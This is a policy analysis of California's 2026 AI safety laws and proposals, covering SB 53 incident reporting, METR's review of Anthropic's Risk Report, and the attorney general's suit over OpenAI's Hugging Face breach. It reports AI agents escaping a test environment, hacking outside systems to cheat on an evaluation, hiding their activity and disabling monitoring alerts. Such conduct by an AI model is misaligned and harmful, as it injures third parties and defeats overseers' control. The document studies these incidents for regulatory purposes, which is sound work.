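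AEI supports mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. That benefit shrinks if the commitments become too vague to break. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

### How far to trust a company's own report

The best evidence on the accuracy of self-written reports comes from a document that SB 53 did not require. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models up to July 15, in which it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR's staff read a private version in which the company was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible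 that the true figure was above two.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%. For October, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That interval is too wide for anyone to be confident whether the true figure was above or below two.

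Anthropic's public sentence was therefore defensible as an estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close to two the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

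The Risk Report was public, so METR's finding is not direct evidence about the accuracy of the confidential summaries that developers file with Cal OES. Anthropic might have given the state the fuller private version or the same optimistic sentence. The attorney general would have a weak case for calling the public sentence misleading under SB 53, because the law has a good-faith exception and METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk.

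Anthropic also disclosed unflattering facts in the report. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also admitted to an 11-month gap, ending in April 2026, in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with revealing alarming information that "it did not have to disclose". SB 53's incident rules would probably not have required Anthropic to report the gap, because a missing safeguard that has hurt nobody doesn't fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

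The report was candid, but one sentence made the pace of research look slower than the private evidence suggested. Public readers could not have detected this, but METR could because Anthropic gave it unpublished data, interviews and the private report.

Even then, Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. No company in the 2025 scoring study had promised outside evaluators that much. But readers still have to trust METR on the redacted points.

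This kind of verification took METR the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. At that rate, reviewing one subject a year at each of eight companies, the top of Brookings' estimate for SB 53's coverage, would take about four person-years. Covering several kinds of risk would multiply the work, and a state office would need staff with rare skills, but the cost would still be small for a state government and trivial for companies of this size.

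A review can also improve the document itself. METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version in response (METR 2026). That review was voluntary, however, and another developer could refuse to take part in one.

### Criticism of the whistleblower rules

Employees can see evidence that outside readers won't find, so their legal protection matters more when companies write their own reports. Winshell (December 2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had left fewer people eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed one of these changes, the removal of contractors, among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

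California's older whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a breach of the framework, so "illusion" is a little too strong. The serious gap is in protection for reporting dangers that break no rule, because SB 53's own protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that a model has been copying files to an outside machine might not qualify.

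Anthropic's missing filters also show why it matters that contractors were removed from SB 53's new whistleblower protections. People working for outside firms may have been well placed to notice that the models were answering questions they should have refused, but the law's new protections would not have covered them if they had warned the state about a danger.

Legal protection is only part of what makes employees willing to speak. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable scores but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of reports from protected employees. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because employees may have seen few problems or been afraid to report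 them.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013, another California disclosure law, also took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law has no revenue threshold, so it covers many companies that SB 53 does not. It has no penalty of its own, so it would probably be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law.

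xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, shortly before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal was a preliminary ruling, so the law's constitutionality remains open.

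The trade secret argument depends on how much detail developers must disclose. A general statement that a developer trained on public websites and licensed books could satisfy curious customers, and competitors would learn almost nothing from it. A detailed list of datasets would be far more useful to authors who suspect that a company used their work, but also to competitors. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level" summary, which limits the harm to developers and probably the benefit to authors.

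The free-speech argument could matter more for frontier safety, because SB 53 also requires companies to publish information. A ruling that California can't require factual statements about training data would encourage a similar challenge to SB 53's transparency reports. SB 53 would be easier to defend in some respects, since it lets developers redact trade secrets and choose the contents of their safety rules.

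### What compliance cost, and what a breach could cost

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a budget or a staff count when it published its framework. The limited evidence suggests that the extra cost was modest. Anthropic (2025) described SB 53 as the result of lessons from SB 1047 when it announced its support for the bill. It later wrote that SB 53 formalized "achievable" practices that responsible developers already followed. Anthropic has an interest in making a law it supported look inexpensive, but its older policy and system cards support the claim. CSIS also found that the state laws that passed mirror existing industry practice.

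OpenAI saved some work by writing one framework for California and Europe. Its later request for a stronger law also suggests that the burden of complying with SB 53 was tolerable, though it may have had political reasons for asking. GPT-5.3-Codex came out five weeks after the law took effect, and critics complained that OpenAI had released it too soon. One release can't rule out delays elsewhere, but it shows that the law did not stop frontier releases.

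The law still creates work for developers. According to the law firm Steptoe, they need public notices and procedures for responding to incidents. Someone also has to check that the company follows its own framework. If this took 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each per year, it would cost $10 million a year. The table compares that hypothetical cost with the maximum fine for one violation.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
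|---|---|---|
| Compliance team, $10 million a year | 2% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| Maximum fine for one violation, $1 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.002% of revenue |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 17.5 hours | 10.5 minutes |

The team would cost the smaller developer as much as ten maximum fines. A cynical manager might hire fewer people and accept the risk, particularly if the attorney general seldom sues. For the larger developer, both figures are too small to affect a major decision. The state would have to prove 100 violations, and win the maximum fine for each, before the penalties reached 0.2% of the developer's revenue.

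A large developer therefore has stronger reasons to comply than the fine. Steptoe warns of lost goodwill among AI users, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could help people who sue it over an injury. Those pressures depend on someone discovering and proving the breach, which is much easier when the company has made a specific promise.

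## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of incident reporting, July to November 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. SB 53's reporting rules had been in force for more than six months, but California concluded the breach fell below their threshold. Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI's statements and from a lawsuit the state brought under much older law.

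### What happened in July

OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Only two models escaped, according to Constantin, but one model can run as hundreds of agents, copies that plan and act on their own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That is about five actions a minute. Yet OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

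The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI, although three voluntary disclosures can't show how common it is.

### Was the breach a critical safety incident?

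SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the breach with each.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What SB 53 also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | The agents entered computer systems without permission | Access to the weights of a frontier model, and a resulting death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
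| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | A death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done | Deception aimed at OpenAI's own controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Pho reports the state's view that the breach did not meet the threshold. The state is clearly right about two of the four kinds of incident, because they require an injury and the breach injured nobody.

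A small change to the wording of the loss-of-control provision made a large difference. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered loss of control that caused property loss. Hugging Face must have spent money investigating and repairing its systems, so OpenAI would have struggled to explain why that version did not apply. Legislators then limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it. A hacked company has also suffered harm, but the signed provision on loss of control counts only bodily harm.

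The breach was too small to fall under the provision on catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data could add to the damage, but a hack of one company would rarely cost more than $1 billion. The state also couldn't add up dozens of smaller incidents to reach that figure, because the damage must come from a single incident. A lawyer might answer that the provision requires only "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and that some harm did follow when the agents evaded control. This reading is strained, because a risk of mass casualties most naturally materializes when the casualties happen, and because legislators had just spent a summer narrowing the list.

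The deception provision offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report the breach. Its exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking part in an evaluation, but the exception would apply only if OpenAI had designed that evaluation to provoke deception. An independent investigation cited in the lawsuit found that the agents tried to conceal their activity, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

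Under SB 53, an agent's deception is reportable only if it is aimed at the developer, so hiding only from Hugging Face would not qualify. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not define. The developer interprets this phrase first, and the state may never hear about an incident that the developer judges too minor to report.

Bonta's allegations make the state's view of the threshold somewhat awkward. Boone quotes him accusing OpenAI of having developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The claim is about OpenAI's models generally, so it doesn't contradict the state's conclusion about July. Bonta also notes that in early October OpenAI reported a separate discovery, that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That seems closer to the deception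 provision than the breach was, though a model can switch off a monitor without deceiving anyone. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders can't know whether OpenAI filed one.

The law may not cover some models that are still in training. Under the statute's text in AGORA's database, a model is a frontier model only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this definition excludes a model that escapes halfway to that total, so the developer would not have to report the escape even if someone died. Models that have passed the threshold are covered before release, because Cal OES's reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use.

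### What reporting could have added

A mandatory report on the breach alone would have added little. SB 53 requires the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have provided all of that in a paragraph, and the state probably learned more from the company's public announcement.

The unannounced incidents matter more. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public log lists only 28 incidents, according to Focal News. If both figures count the same kind of event, which they may not, OpenAI left at least 52 incidents, or about 65%, out of its log. "Lost control" could describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a government database, so the total is hard to interpret without a description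 of each case. It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in a thousand tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million.

Some of the alleged incidents were serious. Bonta describes unauthorized access to code databases and to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. He also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Focal News, the unnamed victims include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, educational institutions and small businesses.

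A regulator could learn from such cases even if nobody was hurt. Suppose that 80 incidents occurred and none caused an injury. Using the same calculation as for years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any one incident causes an injury is

1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

This is much more informative than a single year without a disaster, but still not very reassuring. At a risk of 3.7% per incident, another 80 incidents would have a 95% chance of injuring at least one person. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent and equally dangerous, which becomes less plausible as models get better at hacking. But under SB 53's definitions, the state's annual report could list no critical safety incidents in a year when one developer had 80 losses of control.

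Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November. They support California's general approach but write that the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and consequential.

A lower threshold would not help if developers failed to notice their own accidents, because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Constantin describes a breakout lasting months. Even a very broad reporting law would have produced no early warning if OpenAI didn't recognize these events, but if it saw them and carried on, a reporting duty might have given the state a chance to ask questions before July.

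*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the testing group METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Bonta says OpenAI's own research has since found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. SB 53 sets no standard for how well the monitoring must work.

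### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

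Constantin quotes the proposed definition of a serious incident, which would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is the main improvement, because conduct would count even if the model injured no one and its attempt failed. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify.

The proposal is still narrow. It would not cover the alleged attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, because no third party was involved, and it might not cover an escaped agent that used another company's computers without touching confidential information. Legislators would also have to combine any duty to monitor with a duty to report, because otherwise the state would not learn what developers find.

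OpenAI described the request as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Its conduct gives this claim some support. In August it said that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. It said that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has accepted such expense and delay has an honest reason to want its rivals to do the same, since otherwise it loses time to less careful competitors.

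Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports a less generous interpretation. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, argued that the rules could protect OpenAI's lead because large companies may be able to absorb costs that their competitors can't. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing failure.

How much the rules would protect OpenAI from competition depends on which developers they covered. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they would affect competitors such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford monitoring. SB 53's existing incident rules apply to every frontier developer, and extending those would hurt smaller companies more. Legislators could therefore address much of the worry about competition by choosing the right revenue threshold.

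Asking California to extend the law to this kind of event had another advantage for OpenAI, because it implied that the law did not already cover it. A company that had filed no report would want people to believe that. These advantages to OpenAI don't make the proposal a bad one. Legislators can judge a monitoring rule by the incidents it would detect and the burden it would impose.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

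Unlike Cal OES under SB 53, Bonta's office could demand documents, and it did not first have to show that a critical safety incident had occurred. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) described the subpoena as a response to a series of incidents. Bonta served it on September 30, five days after OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The pause ended the next day, according to the complaint.

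He sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit has two main parts. One accuses OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. The other treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the whole community and that officials can ask a court to stop.

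At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children. The November suit differs because it concerns models that the public couldn't yet use, and victims who had no dealings with OpenAI.

Bonta argues that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A court may find that culture hard to assess, but his claim that OpenAI made misleading statements is more concrete. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If it did, its own account of July is strong evidence against those assurances, because a company watching constantly should not need the victim to tell it about an attack that lasted more than two days.

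The nuisance claim looks more difficult. OpenAI could argue that the attacks harmed particular organizations, which can sue for themselves, rather than the public. Bonta argues that the next loss of control could put any product connected to the internet at risk, so the danger is general and continuing. The alleged incidents after July help his case, because an abatement order is meant to end a danger that still exists.

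Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is right, the state still has only partial information months after the event, even after using subpoenas.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company also promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general.

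The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support part of this reply. They are a reason to investigate other developers too, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own oversight. Bonta's figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI was worse than its competitors, since comparable totals for Anthropic and Meta would require similar investigations.

Companies may conclude from the suit that candor is dangerous. OpenAI announced the breach voluntarily and gave investigators a total that now appears prominently in the case against it. New York City's hiring law created a similar problem for employers. But Bonta is also suing because OpenAI allegedly disclosed too little, so silence wouldn't have been safe either. A mandatory reporting rule would at least take the decision whether to disclose away from the company's lawyers. It would work better if prompt reporting reduced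 a developer's penalties for the accident itself.

### Does the suit use SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and the accounts by Headwaters Wire, Johnson and Boone don't mention an SB 53 claim. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove one.

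Several of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. Bonta claims that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

The older Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages for the state. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it made the monitoring promise in its voluntary policy and not in its legal framework. That distinction matters much less under the older law, because a promise can mislead the public whichever document contains it. The state also doesn't have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk. Courts applying the older law generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive people, whereas SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

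SB 53 could still apply to OpenAI's risk assessments. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind February's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, said OpenAI might have broken the law again. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so for its latest releases. If the group is right, OpenAI broke the law by not publishing an assessment of loss-of-control risk, even though it had no duty to report an actual loss of control.

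### What OpenAI could have to pay

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

That is less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about four minutes. If the court held only one of the two defendants responsible, the penalty would be $200,000.

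But if the unlawful practice was misleading the public, a court might count the misleading statements or the people they reached instead of losses of control. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted many thousands of communications as separate violations. The table shows how far the maximum penalty in the OpenAI case could vary. The last row is an invented example, and the others use Bonta's allegations.

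| What the court counts | Number of violations | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous practice | 1 | $5,000 |
| Losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Hostile actions against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californians who relied on a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |

Even if a court accepted the last count, it would be very unlikely to impose $5 billion, because the $2,500 is an upper limit and judges consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford. Still, the method of counting changes the maximum by a factor of a million, so the $400,000 figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

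The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the challenged practices. The amount could far exceed the penalties because it is not limited to a fixed sum per violation, but it would be difficult to calculate. Experimental models earn nothing from customers during testing, so the state would have to show how much of OpenAI's later profit came from testing too quickly or with too little security. There might be little to surrender if the company was losing money on the products involved.

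An injunction could affect OpenAI most. A judge could order it to stop certain tests until outside experts confirm that the isolation works, or to report every future loss of control to the state. OpenAI has said that stronger security delayed its research, and a delay of several weeks may cost a developer racing its competitors much more than $400,000. The two sides could also agree to such conditions in a settlement, without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

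Either way, the rules would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta, whose models had also broken out, could keep their own practices unless the attorney general sued them too or legislators changed the statute.

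## How California revised its approach, September to December 2026

California needs legislation to change the rules for every developer, not only OpenAI, and it had begun that work by December. In early September, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. He ordered a review of the state's safety rules on September 18 and released the resulting recommendations on November 18. On December 7, state senators introduced bills to slow the development of AI systems that build their own successors. Only the September laws create rules for anyone outside the state government, and neither requires AI companies to be audited.

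### Two laws about auditors

Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill sets up independent verification organizations, which are state-recognized outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and convene working groups on safety standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

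AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that required auditors to pay a fee, publish their procedures and keep records for ten years. Auditors could not have a financial interest in a company they audited beyond their audit fee. They also could not audit a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or take a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it.

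| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Organizations that seek state recognition | AI auditors |
| What they must do | Meet requirements on expertise, methods and independence | Register, and follow standards on independence and reporting |
| What AI companies must do | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start | January 1, 2027; application criteria due by May 1, 2027 | Auditors' duties begin in 2029; the state must set up the registry by December 1, 2027 |

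The 2025 version of AB 1405 applied only to audits that another state law requires. If the final law kept that definition, it may first apply in practice to the chatbot audits under Adam's Law, which begin by January 1, 2029.

Under the final version of SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues over harm (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A court can therefore weigh a good audit against other evidence, such as an employee's ignored warning. The 2025 version was more favorable to companies, because certification would have created a presumption of no liability that the injured person had to overcome. Under the final law, a bad audit could presumably help the injured person, so a company with doubts about its own model has a reason not to commission one.

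SB 813 lost its strongest provisions shortly before it passed. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, defined an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems. It would also have created a state commission on AI standards and required the state to develop minimum safety standards. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on August 24. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the change but still considered a state framework premature.

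### The executive order and the November report

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* brought forward the agency's deadlines under both laws. It also gave the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and asked whether four ideas would be feasible and effective:

- Large frontier developers would host verification organizations in their labs for regular audits.
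- Independent reviewers would verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would have a "kill switch", and a verification organization would keep checking that it worked.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of losses of control.

In the order, Newsom cited AI agents' hacks of other companies, some of which went unnoticed for months, and individuals' apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) names the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new incident definition should cover. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, calls the order a "change of tune" from the 2024 veto and reports that Newsom had floated a special legislative session.

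The agency consulted four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its report, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state write baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check systems during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

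The order's four questions covered neither state-written standards nor the cap. The standards are the more surprising addition because legislators had cut a similar provision from SB 813 less than three months earlier.

All of these recommendations would need to pass the legislature to become law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the pledge doesn't commit him to signing any particular bill.

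Even if legislators vote quickly, the law might not change soon. As Moses points out, California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028. Legislators could make it effective sooner with an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

### The December "speed limits" bill

Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on the first day of the new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring it. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill's restrictions as "speed limits".

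Leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would also cap the share of computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives incident reports under SB 53, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

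A second article, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), reports that Cal OES could impose the limits only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Cal OES could then also require developers to spend a percentage of their computing power on reducing risk. Under this account, the limits might never apply, whereas the standing cap in the first account would bind companies from the start.

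A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement would not necessarily limit its speed. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100 units of computing power could use 20 for self-improvement. If it doubled its total to 200 units, it could use 40 and still comply. The cap would therefore have to tighten as companies grew, which is a good reason to review it every quarter.

A waiting period would slow development more directly. If a company trains a new generation every three months with the help of the previous one, a one-month wait would stretch the cycle to four months, and the company would produce three generations a year instead of four. The effect would be smaller if staff could prepare the next training run during the wait.

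Self-improvement will be difficult to define. The governor's summary describes a model that designs its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a company might escape the cap by having an engineer approve each step. A definition that covered any use of AI in AI research could restrict even an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug. Legislators could avoid both problems by basing the definition on how much of the research AI carries out, but evaluators would then need a reliable way to measure that.

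Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. That would spare small companies, but a sixth lab could catch up without facing any limits. Becker also said the cost of the independent evaluations was still unknown.

Senator McNerney introduced a separate bill to temporarily pause recursive self-improvement, and another to require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators SB 813 creates. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package introduced that day also included safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. All of these bills are at the start of the legislative process.

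### What came back from SB 1047

Much of the vetoed 2024 bill returned in some form. The table compares the 2024 bill with the November report and Becker's bill, and gives the main evidence that officials and supporters cite.

| Subject | SB 1047, 2024 | Proposals of late 2026 | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Returns, with outside verification; the state could also order a shutdown | Dozens of escapes from testing |
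| Outside checks | Annual audits | Return in a stronger form, with testing from training through deployment | Hacking that went unnoticed for months |
| Incident reports | Due within 72 hours, including some autonomous behavior without injuries | A broader duty returns, to cover losses of control | The Hugging Face breach |
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols and may not create unreasonable risks | New: the state writes baseline standards | The recent incidents and the lack of federal rules |
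| Self-improvement | No specific limit | New: a cap on computing power and a waiting period | Warnings from AI companies and their employees |
| Coverage | Very large and expensive models | All AI companies in the report; five labs in Becker's bill | No evidence specific to either choice |

The return of the shutdown requirement is the clearest reversal. During revisions to SB 53 in July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model. Sixteen months later, the state's report recommended requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and letting officials order them to do so.

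Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Standards for all AI companies would address that objection, but they could impose the same fixed costs on a startup with ten employees as on OpenAI. Legislators could reduce this problem by basing the standards on what a model can do, so that a company with a harmless product would have to prove little.

### How much the incidents justify

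A law written after one alarming event can fit that event too closely. The breach at Hugging Face was unusual in many ways, and a statute about agents that hack other companies during tests might do nothing about the next kind of accident. Legislators in a hurry may also accept provisions they would otherwise have examined more carefully.

However, the state is relying on more than one incident. Bonta said in December that OpenAI had acknowledged 79 others, in which it lost control of models or the models gained access to outside networks. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed breakouts. The count of 79 comes from OpenAI, and the cases may vary greatly in seriousness, but together these disclosures show that developers have trouble containing their models.

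The incidents support some of the proposals much better than others. The case for broader incident reporting is very strong, because a serious loss of control has already fallen below California's reporting threshold. The incidents also support independent checks on how companies isolate and monitor their tests. They are weaker evidence for state standards that cover every AI company, since the known breakouts happened at a few large developers.

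They provide even less evidence about self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reportedly trying to cheat on a test, not to design a successor. The case for limits rests mostly on the pace of AI research and on expert warnings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and Anthropic has warned that self-improvement could lead to a loss of human control. According to Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement about pacing automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, which is different from asking one state to impose a cap.

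These warnings deserve weight because some come from companies that would lose time under a limit. A state that waited for self-improvement to cause an accident might also act too late. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California will need to respond to the problem. But monthly reports would give the state evidence it lacks, and they would burden companies much less than a badly chosen cap. A cap that applied only after a finding of danger therefore fits the present evidence better than a fixed one.

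### Who would recognize an emergency

A shutdown power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face. Neither a kill switch nor a state order would have helped while nobody at OpenAI knew anything was wrong, so better monitoring and faster reporting would have to come first.

Officials might also order a shutdown when there is no emergency. Suppose that one alert in 100 is real and that officials correctly judge 90% of real alerts and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 alerts, they would order shutdowns in nine of the ten real emergencies and in 99 of the 990 false alarms, so about 92% of their orders would be mistakes.

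Those mistakes could be expensive. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, and customers such as hospitals might depend on its models. Officials without AI expertise would struggle to question a company that insisted an alert was harmless.

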